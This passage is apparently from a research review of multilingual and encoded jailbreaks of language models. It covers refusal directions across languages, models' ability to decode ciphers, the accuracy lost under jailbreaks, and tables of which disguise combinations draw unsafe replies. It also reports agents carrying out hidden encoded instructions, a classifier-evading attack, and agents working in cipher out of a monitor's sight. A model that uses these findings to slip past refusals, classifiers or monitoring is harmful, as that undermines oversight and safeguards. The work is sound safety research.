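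Refusals alone are hard to interpret. In Yoruba, for example, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals depended little on whether a request was harmful, even though its activations carried that information.

However, the harmful and harmless requests in PolyRefuse come from different collections. The harmless ones are ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset, and they also differ from the harmful ones in subject and style. A high AUC could partly reflect those differences. The steering results are better evidence, because a direction that captured only style probably wouldn't restore refusals.

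In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) found a similar shift in a different signal, the direction that separates a model's usual assistant behavior from playing another character. They measured this direction in Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. The directions from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.89, so noise explains little of the difference.

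The model's default state was also further from the assistant end in languages with less text. A cut-off based on English activations put the default on the assistant side in English but on the other side in all 30 other languages. This could make role-play jailbreaks easier in those languages, although it doesn't measure refusal. When the researchers pushed the model away from the assistant end during a role-play jailbreak, using each language's own direction instead of the English one produced harmful help only 2.1 points more often.

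### A signal that points elsewhere

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about some of the same languages. Its authors, Oppong and colleagues, calculated a difference in means separately for English and for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then measured how much of the English one each language retained:

share retained = (r_English · r_other) ÷ (r_English · r_English)

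This equals the cosine of the angle between the two directions, multiplied by the length of the other language's r relative to the English one. The result can be low because the other language's r is short or because it points in a different direction. The share retained was highest for Swahili in Llama, where a cosine of 0.46 and a relative length of about 0.59 give the 27% that the paper reports. For Twi in Llama, the relative length was only slightly lower, at about 0.48, but the cosine was 0.12, so the share retained was 6%. Most of the difference between the two languages came from the angle, which was about 62 degrees for Swahili and 83 for Twi.

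Several results were negative. In Llama, for example, harmful Amharic requests scored slightly lower on average along the English direction than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful Amharic requests scored higher than harmless ones, also in a version of Llama with about 8 billion parameters. The two teams used different requests and read different layers, 16 in one study and 10 in the other. Aziz and colleagues also derived their direction from ten languages combined instead of English alone. But removing the combined direction reduced refusals in Llama about as much as removing the English one, so the choice of languages probably matters less than the layer or the requests.

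Oppong and colleagues also compared literal translations with versions that native speakers had adapted to local culture. The two versions gave nearly the same direction within each language, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.996, so cultural wording explains little of the gap with English. They did not add or remove any directions and describe their evidence as correlational.

### What *Minionese* found inside three models

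Ifebi and colleagues had better data for separating harm from style, because each harmful request in *Minionese* has a closely matched harmless counterpart. They trained a separate probe for every language and layer, and tested each on unseen requests in the same language. In the top three of their four resource levels, AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. At the lowest level, AUC declined, and in Yoruba and Zulu it approached chance in the late layers.

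They then compared the directions the probes had learned. The harmfulness directions of high-resource languages were 40 to 65 degrees from the English one, and those of the lowest-resource languages were about 85 to 90 degrees from it. They conclude that in medium-resource languages the model usually represents the harm, but the signal aligns too poorly with the refusal direction to reach the threshold. In the lowest-resource languages, the harm signal itself also weakens.

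The first part of this explanation is missing a step, because the reported angles are between the harm signals of two languages, while the threshold rule depends on the angle between a harm signal and the refusal direction. A language's harm signal could point away from the English one and still lie fairly close to the refusal direction.

Large angles can also come from noise. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. A probe trained on 770 requests has many ways to separate them, so even two probes trained on different English requests could point in somewhat different directions. Ifebi and colleagues don't report the angle between two such English probes.

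The threshold is also uncertain, because τ was set to 0.95 without explanation and the scale of the activations differs between models. Along the main refusal direction, the gap between harmful and harmless English requests was 9.7 in Qwen and 2.8 in Llama, so the same threshold is much stricter for one model than the other. Counts of requests that fall below it don't show where each model starts to refuse.

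One of their results also fits poorly with the two-step account. If recognizing harm leads to refusal, languages with a stronger harm signal should usually have a stronger refusal signal. Across languages, the two signals were positively correlated in Qwen (0.53) but negatively correlated in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79). Ifebi and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the signals are separate, but that doesn't explain why a stronger harm signal would go with a weaker refusal signal in two models and not in the third.

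They looked for further refusal directions, fitting up to five per model. Only the first separated harmful from harmless requests well across languages, which supports Wang and colleagues' finding of one shared direction. But even the first direction barely separated the two kinds of request in Swahili or in languages at the lowest resource level.

The paper's main figures use only translated requests, and it shows no comparable measurements for transliterated or code-switched ones. It infers from success rates that transliteration destroys the harm signal and that code-switching disrupts language identification. *Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement* (2026) did measure mixed-language requests, scoring them along a refusal direction, but it selected mixtures for their low scores, so it doesn't show how ordinary code-switching affects those scores.

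### Why two probes can disagree

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from the choice of probe. A probe trained on English and applied to another language can use only the difference between harmful and harmless requests that it learned in English, whereas one trained in the language it tests can use any difference between them.

If each activation had just two numbers, harm might raise the first in English and the second in Twi. A Twi probe would then work perfectly, but the English probe would do no better than chance. Harm might instead raise the first number in both languages, with every Twi request starting much lower. The English probe would then rank the Twi requests correctly but label them all harmless. Its AUC would be perfect because AUC depends only on the ranking, but its accuracy would be 50% with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

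| Harm signal in the other language | Probe trained in that language | English probe, AUC | English probe, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as in English | High | High | High |
| Same direction, but all scores lower | High | High | Near chance |
| Different direction | High | Near chance | Near chance |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |

Aziz and colleagues' results mostly fit the second row, and Oppong and colleagues' results mostly fit the third. Ifebi and colleagues put middle-resource languages in the third row and the lowest-resource ones between the third and fourth. Aswal and Jaiswal's English probe failed on respelled requests in late layers, which could fit any of the last three rows.

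The conflict over Yoruba is harder to explain this way. Aziz and colleagues could detect harm in Yoruba with a direction derived from other languages, while Ifebi and colleagues' probes, trained on Yoruba itself, approached chance in late layers. A probe trained on enough Yoruba data should do at least as well there as one trained on other languages, since it could learn the same direction. Both teams used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 at the same sizes, but they read different layers, and the harmless counterparts in *Minionese* are much harder to tell from harmful requests than Alpaca's instructions are. Running both probes on both datasets would show which difference matters.

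### Where in the network the signal is lost

The studies also disagree about the depth at which the signal fails, partly because they looked in different places:

| Study | Layers | Result in the languages with the least text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | The layer that gave the best refusal direction | Yoruba separates less clearly than English |
| Aziz and colleagues | 10 in Llama, 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma | Harm is detectable, but scores are lower |
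| Oppong and colleagues | 14 to 24, with main results at 16 | Little of the English signal remains |
| Ivanova | All layers, compared with layer 30 | The best match with English is later for Bashkir and earlier for Tajik |
| Ifebi and colleagues | All layers | Separation is poor by the middle and doesn't recover |

Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30. Across all layers, the match with English was strongest around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. This could also affect the other results, since a study that reads one fixed layer could report that a signal is missing when it is strongest at another layer. Bashkir may peak later because the model needs more layers to assemble rare words from fragments, but that wouldn't explain why Tajik peaks earlier.

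Later layers may not be able to use a harmfulness signal that appears at an unusual depth. In that case, a probe could detect that a request is harmful even though the model answers it. To test this, researchers would have to copy activations from an English request into the same request in Bashkir, one layer at a time, and see which replacement restores refusal. Oppong et al. and Ifebi et al. leave such experiments for future work.

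Loss of the harm signal is probably not the usual cause of failed refusals in languages that the model understands reasonably well. The English direction still controls refusal in nearly all of these languages, and adding it restores many refusals. For the languages with the least text, the evidence conflicts, and models may fail both to recognise harm and to trigger refusal. All of this evidence comes from open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the findings may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

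### Encoding a request and changing its language

There is much less work of this kind on encodings, perhaps because the small models whose internals researchers can examine often can't read them. None of the models in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) could decode text with the alphabet shifted by 13 places, and Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64 either. If a model can't read a request, its activations contain no harm signal. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary text did no better than chance on a cipher the model couldn't read, but detected harmful content once the model had learned the cipher.

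None of these studies measured activations for requests that were both encoded and in another language, and possibly no published study has. A suitable experiment would compare four versions of each request: plain English, encoded English, a translation, and an encoded translation. It would measure the harm signal and the push toward refusal in each, using a model that can read all four.

The threshold rule suggests why the fourth version matters. Suppose again that the model refuses above 0.5 and that the plain request scores 0.64. If encoding and translation each lower the score by 0.1, either one alone leaves it at 0.54 and the model refuses. Together they lower it to 0.44, and the model answers. Two disguises that each fail alone could therefore succeed together, even though their effects on the activations only add up. If both weaken the same part of the signal, though, the second might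 lower the score very little.

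## What decoding costs the model

Besides making a request harder to read, a second disguise can make the model's answer worse.

### Three chances multiplied together

The earlier formula for reading and answering a disguised request therefore needs a third factor, the chance that the answer is useful:

success = P(decodes) × P(doesn't refuse, once decoded) × P(useful answer, once it answers)

Here "decodes" includes reading a translated or romanized request. Each chance depends on the step before it, so the formula doesn't require the steps to be independent.

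Suppose a model decodes 95% of requests with one layer of disguise and answers 40% of those it decodes, so it answers 38% overall. With a second layer, it decodes 60% and answers 55% of those, or 33% overall. The second layer makes the model more likely to answer a request it has decoded, but still lowers the overall success rate. To match the one-layer rate, the model would have to decode about 69% of the two-layer requests (0.38 ÷ 0.55). If 90% of the one-layer answers and 70% of the two-layer answers are useful, the success rates fall to 34% and 23%, and the gap between them widens from 5 to 11 percentage points.

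A judge that only checks for refusals would rate the two-layer disguise as much stronger than the one-layer disguise, even though the second layer leads to fewer real answers. If the model never refuses a request it can't decode, it responds without refusing to 0.38 + 0.05 = 43% of the one-layer requests and to 0.33 + 0.40 = 73% of the two-layer ones.

### Which encodings a model can read

Small open models often can't decode an encoded prompt at all. For this reason, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports no jailbreak results for a 13-place letter shift, and Base64 results only for the two Qwen models that could read it. About a fifth of their replies scored above 0.3 on the StrongREJECT scale, and the two models averaged 0.14 and 0.11.

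*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small models could write out English text that had been disguised in 19 ways, from Base64 and Morse code to look-alike letters. Even with close matches counted as correct, Llama-3.1-8B recovered nothing from 12 of the 19, and Mistral-7B recovered nothing from 14.

Researchers who don't check whether a model can decode a request may wrongly conclude that a guard model recognized the harm and let the request through. Guard models return only a verdict and can't be asked to decode a text, so Zhang and colleagues used a probe trained on plain English instead. With one letter-shift cipher, the probe seemed to show that Llama Guard recognized the harm in 77 of 100 requests, but the guard blocked none of them. The ordinary Llama model of the same family had failed to decode any of these requests, so Zhang and colleagues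 concluded that the probe was responding to surface features of the text.

Larger models decoded more accurately, though not always by much. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gave models three examples of plain and enciphered text and asked them to decode a new one. Across nine ciphers, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 45% right, and OpenAI's o1 got 41%. Four of the five open chat models scored below 1%. Claude scored 83% on the cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, but 2% on the Vigenère cipher, in which a keyword sets a different shift for each letter.

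These scores probably understate how well the models could have read a jailbreak. A single wrong character counted as failure, and some texts contained passport numbers or similar details that a model can't guess from context. The models also had to work out the rule from the examples, whereas an attacker can name it.

### Probable text is easier to decode

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden text was a probable sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was improbable. Undoing a letter shift is mechanical, so the content of the message shouldn't affect accuracy. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, since a model that has learned to predict likely text tends to produce likely text, even when the task has only one right answer.

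A model's familiarity with the cipher also affects how well it decodes. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong version is fluent and has the same number of words. If a model makes this kind of error with a disguised request, it may answer a different request from the one the user made.

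Models trained to reason step by step make fewer of these errors but show the same pattern. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated the test on an early version of o1, which decoded 92% of the most probable texts and 47% of the least probable. It also tended to write more reasoning before answering when the text was improbable. It handled the rare shift about as well as the common one when the text was probable, but did worse on the rare shift as the text became less probable. For that model, at least, an unusual rule combined with an unusual message seems to be harder than either alone.

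### Encoding a low-resource language

Encoded text in a low-resource language should be harder to decode than encoded English, although this is an inference and not a test result. A model assigns a lower probability to a sentence in Zulu or Hmong than to its English equivalent, and it knows less of the language, so it is less able to notice and correct a wrong letter. Even if it decodes the text perfectly, it must still understand the language, and GPT-4 gave clear replies to only a third of Yong and colleagues' unencoded Hmong requests.

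Some scripts also make the encoded text longer. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte and a Devanagari character takes three. The English sentence about the weather from the first section becomes 40 characters of Base64. Its Hindi translation is shorter on the page but becomes 76.

The nearest test comes from research on language learning. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) wanted languages that no model had seen, so they swapped the letters of ten real ones, including Hindi, Turkish and French, according to a secret table. When GPT-5.1 was given only the enciphered text to translate into English, it produced unrelated sentences. Models also failed to undo the cipher when given explicit step-by-step instructions.

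This leaves the inference untested because the languages all have a fair amount of text online, there was no enciphered English for comparison, and a secret table is much harder to undo than Base64 or a known shift. The inference may also fail for a model that can run code, because a program decodes Base64 equally well whatever language the text is in, and the model would then only have to understand the result.

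### Decoding and acting in 2026 models

Chen, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits*, measured decoding separately from what happened next. They studied AI agents that read a file in which an outsider had hidden an encoded instruction. This isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense, since the instruction comes from a file and not from the user, but the measurements correspond to separate steps in the formula. One version used a letter shift. The other added a second layer of encryption, which a supplied program could undo. These are the results for five of the eight models, over 139 cases each:

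| Model | Decoded, one layer | Decoded, two layers | Carried out once decoded, one layer | Carried out once decoded, two layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.9% | 94.2% | 44.4% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.4% | 36.0% | 33.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | n/a |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 84.2% | 93.5% | 56.4% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.4% | 38.8% | 7.3% | 11.1% |

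The decoding columns show how often each agent decoded the text, not its ability to do so. GPT-6 Sol tried to decode the text in only 33% of the one-layer cases but in 98% of the two-layer ones, which explains most of the difference between its decoding rates. The supplied program also did the hard part of the second layer, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a model could undo two layers unaided.

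More surprisingly, the last two columns show that the share of decoded instructions that agents carried out fell with a second layer in six of the seven models that can be compared. It should have risen if the second layer weakened a model's caution. An elaborately hidden instruction may look more suspicious, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this. The cases that an agent decoded also differed between the two versions.

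Even fairly small open models can now decode a letter shift. When the file labeled a line as ciphertext without explaining how to decode it, Muse-Glimmer-30B still recovered 83% of the instructions and Qwen3.8-27B recovered 64%. The older Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters could not undo a 13-place shift at all. The comparison isn't exact, because some agents may have decoded the text by running scripts.

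### The jailbreak tax

A model can decode a request, agree to answer it and still answer badly. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss and devised a way to measure it. They used questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, because few people can judge whether dangerous instructions would work and the unrestricted version of a model is rarely available for comparison. They then made models refuse these questions. In some tests, they instructed or trained the model not to answer questions on the subject. In others, they reworded mathematics problems around alarming subjects so that the model's existing safety training would lead it to refuse.

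They then jailbroke the models and compared accuracy with that of the original, unrestricted model:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under PAIR, the rewording attack, the tax was as high as 91%, which would leave an accuracy of about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy. Simply countermanding the instruction to refuse restored full accuracy, so the loss came from the attacks, not from the training or instructions that made the models refuse.

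Of the eight attacks Nikolić and colleagues tested, only translation disguised the request. Translating into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili reduced the 70B model's accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems by more than 40%. The researchers found no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. The loss was about as large for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as for the smaller ones, which suggested that more capable models would lose accuracy too.

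### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude models

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to five Claude models. Most of the 28 came from people who had been trying to break Anthropic's deployed safeguards. The questions came from five biology and science benchmarks and were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse them. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

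Averaged over the benchmarks and jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as it needed, lost 7.7%. The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak and the average with one, on three of the benchmarks:

| Model | WMDP (biology facts) | GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | CloningScenarios (laboratory planning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% → 55.1% | 64.6% → 39.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% |
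| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% → 77.8% | 74.2% → 56.6% | 66.7% → 48.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% → 82.4% | 83.3% → 68.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 89.9% → 87.8% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

Most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss comes from CloningScenarios, where it is about 25%. The loss averages 3.5% on the other four benchmarks.

Decoding ability explains much of the difference in accuracy between models. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found a correlation of 0.79 between decoding success and accuracy. Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Base64 and Morse code caused almost no loss of accuracy in the stronger models, while a few elaborate ciphers remained difficult for all of them. The number of tokens a jailbreak added predicted the loss of accuracy well, but how unusual those tokens were did not. Long encodings therefore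 seem to reduce accuracy more than strange ones, which fits the concern about using Base64 with scripts that need more bytes per character.

The loss was greater on tasks that need reasoning. It averaged 21.8% across all the models on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering adds about 25 points to normal accuracy, and 12.0% on WMDP, where reasoning adds one point. The researchers suggest that decoding competes with reasoning for the same capacity, and that small errors then build up at each step. They didn't test this explanation, and with five benchmarks the pattern is only suggestive.

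The loss was also larger in a preliminary test of agents. By default, an agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain English, which a monitoring system could easily read. The researchers therefore told a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training to keep writing in the disguised form. Its average loss over nine jailbreaks was 40%. The loss was under 2% with a 13-place shift but 61% with Morse code, which the model could read almost perfectly in single questions. The agents often slipped back into plain text despite the instruction, so the loss from working entirely in cipher is still unknown.

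### Why the two studies disagree

Nikolić and colleagues leave out questions that the jailbroken model doesn't answer, so their tax corresponds roughly to the third factor in the formula. Zhu and colleagues count every question, so a failure to decode lowers accuracy just as a reasoning error does. The accuracy loss they report therefore combines the first and third factors, and multiplying it by a separate decoding rate would count decoding failures twice.

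The studies also tested different attacks on different models. Most of the earlier attacks left the request in readable English, so being better at decoding would not have helped much. The three Llama models belong to one generation and differ mainly in size, whereas the Claude models span several releases and include one with extended reasoning. Trying ten ways of asking also recovers some accuracy that a single attempt would lose.

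Multiple-choice questions make the losses in the Claude study look smaller than they would be for open-ended requests, such as requests for written instructions. A model that decoded nothing and guessed among four options would still score about 25%. Haiku 4.5 normally scores 64.6% on GPQA Diamond, so guessing would look like a 61% loss instead of a 100% loss. In five of the ten ways of asking, the model also saw the answer options in plain text after reasoning about the encoded question, which could help if it had decoded only part of the question.

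### Why safety cases shouldn't rely on the tax

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A developer might use one to argue that jailbroken models perform too badly to help an attacker much. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this argument, because the loss in performance shrinks as models improve and one attack already avoids it.

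That attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, leaves the question in plain text rather than a cipher and adds a string of characters that misleads the classifier screening the conversation. It got past Anthropic's deployed classifier in 92% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Most of the other jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier. One elaborate cipher did so in 52% to 92% of attempts, but it lowered the model's accuracy by about a third.

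Many of the disguises that the model could undo with little loss in performance would have failed against the deployed classifier, so the small average loss doesn't mean that 28 working attacks left the model's abilities intact. Zhu and colleagues also assume that losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones, and they tested only Claude models. They recommend that developers measure the loss for each combination of model, jailbreak and task before assuming that a jailbreak makes the model less dangerous.

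### What a stronger model does with the decoded request

Better decoding removes the main obstacle to layered disguises. Suppose a newer model in the invented example decodes 98% of requests, whether they have one layer or two. If it still answers 40% of the one-layer requests it decodes and 55% of the two-layer ones, the success rate becomes 39% for one layer and 54% for two. The second layer used to lower the success rate, but now it raises it.

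But the model's refusal rate may change. Opus 4.6 most often did best when the prompt told it to write out the decoded question before answering. Writing out a harmful request would put it in plain English, where safety training is strongest. If the model then answered only 10% of the requests it had decoded, success would be about 0.10 with either disguise, so the extra layer would not help the attacker.

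Evidence is mixed on whether being able to decode a prompt makes a model easier to jailbreak. In 2023, GPT-4 was easier to jailbreak with Base64 than GPT-3.5 Turbo because GPT-4 could read Base64, as mismatched generalization predicts. Among the 2026 agents, Claude Haiku 5.5 decoded 77 of the one-layer instructions, over half the total, but carried out only 2 of those, so a model can decode an instruction without obeying it. GPT-6 Sol decoded 131 of the 139 two-layer instructions and carried out 41.

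## Whether combined disguises compound

Attackers usually combine several techniques in a jailbreak, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a proposed standard for testing models. Some change the form of the request, as a disguise does. Others add context around it, such as a role for the model to play or invented examples of an assistant complying. Two techniques compound if together they raise the success rate by more than their separate effects predict, but there is more than one way to calculate that prediction.

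### Four cells and two predictions

Measuring this takes four success rates for the same requests: with neither disguise, with each one alone, and with both. Here is an invented case:

| | Not translated | Translated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not encoded | 5% | 20% |
| Encoded | 20% | 35% |

Each disguise alone adds 15 points. Adding the two effects predicts 5 + 15 + 15 = 35%, which is exactly the result. The interaction is the difference between the result and that prediction:

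interaction = both − first alone − second alone + neither

Here it is 35 − 20 − 20 + 5 = 0, so the disguises don't compound.

Statisticians often multiply odds instead. Odds are successes divided by failures, so each disguise raises them from 5/95 to 20/80, a factor of 4.75. Applying that factor twice to 5/95 gives odds of about 1.19, or a success rate of 54%. A rate of 35% is well below that, so by this standard the disguises interfere with each other.

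Both methods are legitimate. Percentage points show how many more requests the attacker gets answered, but adding them can predict a rate above 100%. Multiplying odds avoids that problem and fits the threshold rule for refusal. If each disguise lowers every request's score by a fixed amount, and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the odds approximately multiply. A result below the odds prediction could therefore mean that the disguises weaken the same part of the signal, or that the model can no longer read some of the requests.

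The interaction is also hard to measure precisely, because it combines the errors of four rates. With 100 different requests in each cell of the invented case, chance could move it by about 15 points either way. Using the same requests in every cell usually reduces the error.

### Stacking and trying again

Stacking puts both disguises in one prompt. An attacker could instead send one encoded prompt and one translated prompt, and count the request as answered if either works. In the invented case, each of these prompts fails 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 64% of the time, so at least one succeeds on 36% of requests, one percentage point more than the stacked prompt.

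Coverage can therefore be high even if disguises don't compound. The 79% that Yong and colleagues reported for four low-resource languages is a coverage figure, because they counted an attack as successful if any one of the languages worked. Any result for the best of many combinations is also a coverage figure.

### One role-play prompt in ten languages

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tested harmful requests with translation, with a role-play attack, with both and with neither. Native speakers translated 315 English requests into nine languages, three each from the high-, medium- and low-resource groups. The researchers sent the originals and translations to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, alone and with AIM, a popular role-play prompt left in English. GPT-4 judged the replies, using a separate label for irrelevant or incoherent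 ones.

The table shows the rates of unsafe replies, averaged over the nine languages, and the two predictions that follow from them:

| Model | Neither | Translation | Role-play | Both | Predicted by adding | Predicted by multiplying odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.6% | 10.2% | 72.1% | 80.9% | 81.6% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 28.3% | 40.7% | 33.3% | 72% |

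Measured in percentage points, the disguises show almost no interaction for GPT-3.5 Turbo and a positive interaction of about 7 points for GPT-4. Both models' rates of unsafe replies are well below the odds predictions. Those predictions are uncertain because GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to only 3 of the 315 plain English requests. If it had given 6, its predicted rate would drop from 72% to 56%, still above the 41% observed.

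With the role-play, the gap in unsafe replies between English and the other languages stayed between 9 and 10 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and widened from 5 points to 12 for GPT-4. But the differences among the other languages nearly disappeared. Without the role-play, both models gave unsafe replies about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. With it, the rates for low-resource and high-resource languages were 45% and 40% for GPT-4, and 79% and 82% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Deng and colleagues suggest that the role-play dominates the model's decision, so the language of the request matters much less.

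Translating the role-play prompt along with the request, rather than the request alone, reduced the unsafe rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 81% to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. The researchers think the model no longer fully understood its instructions. The rate for an attack entirely in English was 72%, so translating only the request helped the attack, while translating both parts hurt it. Most multilingual benchmarks translate the whole prompt, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so they can't separate these effects. The same explanation may apply to Lee and colleagues' Korean results, in which translating a complete jailbreak made it less effective on open models.

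Deng and colleagues also measured coverage, counting a request as successful if any of the languages worked. By this measure, translation alone succeeded on 27% of requests against GPT-4, about as many as the role-play did in English. Translation and role-play together succeeded on 79%, compared with an average of 41% for a single language. Trying more languages thus added 38 points, while moving from English to an average foreign language had added 12.

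If success in each language had been independent, GPT-4 with role-play would have given an unsafe reply to 99% of the requests in at least one of the nine languages. The actual figure was about 79%, because attacks in different languages tended to fail on the same requests.

### Two more attacks on six later models

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested two attacks in ten languages. The logic attack rewrites a request as a formula in formal logic and presents it as an exercise. For the other languages, the researchers translated only the words in the formula. The formula disguises the request in a way fairly similar to an encoding. The other attack, which this section calls the prompt attack, uses fixed instructions that forbid common ways of refusing, plus a string of characters that makes the model more likely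 to begin its response by complying. The researchers used a version optimized against GPT-4o.

They ran both attacks on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and on the 520 in AdvBench. GPT-4o judged the replies as safe, unsafe or invalid. The table gives unsafe rates on HarmBench, first in English and then averaged over the other nine languages, with the interaction in percentage points:

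| Model | No attack | Logic attack | Interaction | Prompt attack | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0%, 3.3% | 6.0%, 11.4% | +8 | 0.0%, 26.1% | +29 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0%, 5.2% | 61.0%, 58.1% | −4 | 15.0%, 29.9% | +14 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 13.5%, 24.1% | 66.5%, 51.9% | −25 | 47.5%, 70.8% | +13 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.0%, 32.7% | 74.0%, 53.7% | −47 | 94.5%, 84.4% | −37 |
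| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 2.0%, 14.4% | 59.5%, 48.5% | −23 | 99.5%, 90.3% | −22 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 11.5%, 24.0% | 80.0%, 53.0% | −40 | 99.0%, 85.6% | −26 |

Atil and colleagues emphasize the negative results. When they ranked the languages by safety across the six models, English was the safest for plain requests but the least safe under the logic attack. Telugu was the third least safe for plain requests and the safest under both attacks. They suggest that the attacks work better in high-resource languages because models are better at interpreting unusual prompts in those languages.

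A ceiling effect explains some of the negative interactions. The prompt attack already got unsafe replies to 99% of English requests from the smaller Qwen model, so another disguise could add at most one percentage point. But a ceiling can't explain why some combinations got fewer unsafe replies than either part alone. The smaller Llama model gave unsafe replies to 50% of plain Telugu requests and 74% of English logic prompts, but only 40% of Telugu logic prompts. The model probably had more trouble understanding the combined prompts. Invalid replies don't count as unsafe in these figures, so a model that can't work out the request looks safer.

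The results for Claude Sonnet 4 are the clearest case of compounding. On HarmBench, the prompt attack produced no unsafe replies in English, but it produced them for 45% of requests in Chinese, 44% in Turkish and 47.5% in Swahili. The model gave unsafe replies to at most 6% of plain requests in any of these languages. On AdvBench, the attack's success rate was 0.2% in English and 51% or 52% in the other three languages. The rates in those three languages are far higher than adding or multiplying odds would predict.

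Atil and colleagues observed that Claude usually recognized the manipulation in English and refused. If Anthropic had trained it to resist such prompts mostly in English, mismatched generalization would apply to recognizing attacks as well as harmful requests. The attack worked much better in Chinese than in Telugu (16%) or Bengali (13%), so a shortage of text in the language doesn't explain the results. GPT-4o was most vulnerable in Bengali, where the prompt attack succeeded on 82% of requests, compared with 15% in English and no more than 39% in any other language.

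Compounding also occurred with the logic attack, which is more relevant here because it combines two disguises. Claude gave unsafe replies to 6% of requests in plain English, 6% in plain Swahili, 6% as English logic and 29.5% as Swahili logic. The corresponding AdvBench figures were 0.4%, 1.5%, 3.5% and 25.6%. The threshold rule allows for this kind of result, but it was unusual, as the same combination in German, Korean or Telugu succeeded on at most 6% of requests.

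Whether the language gap widens or shrinks under attack seems to depend on how well the attack works in English. In the table, the four attacks that succeeded on less than half of the English requests did better on average in the other languages, while the eight that succeeded on more than half did worse. Some of this pattern would appear by chance, because an unusually high or low result in one language tends to look extreme beside an average of nine languages. Role-play on GPT-3.5 Turbo is an exception, since it worked on 72% of English requests and still did better in other languages.

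The logic results also depend on wording. When Atil and colleagues replaced the words in the formulas with synonyms, success rates often changed greatly, so an interaction of a few percentage points probably means little.

Long conversations also seem to reduce the importance of language. Marx and Dunaiski found that single translated requests were ineffective against commercial models, but that conversations of several messages often succeeded, whether or not they were translated. Translation only sometimes helped. The conversations got harmful replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku 53% of the time in English, 60% in Afrikaans and 42% in Kiswahili. With GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 84% in English and 78% in Afrikaans.

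### Code-mixing and respelling

Aswal and Jaiswal came closer to testing two everyday disguises together. Their success rates for the 460 requests, averaged over six settings of the model's randomness, were:

| Model | English | Code-mixed | Code-mixed and respelled | Relevance of replies to the respelled version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 24% | 50% | 99% |
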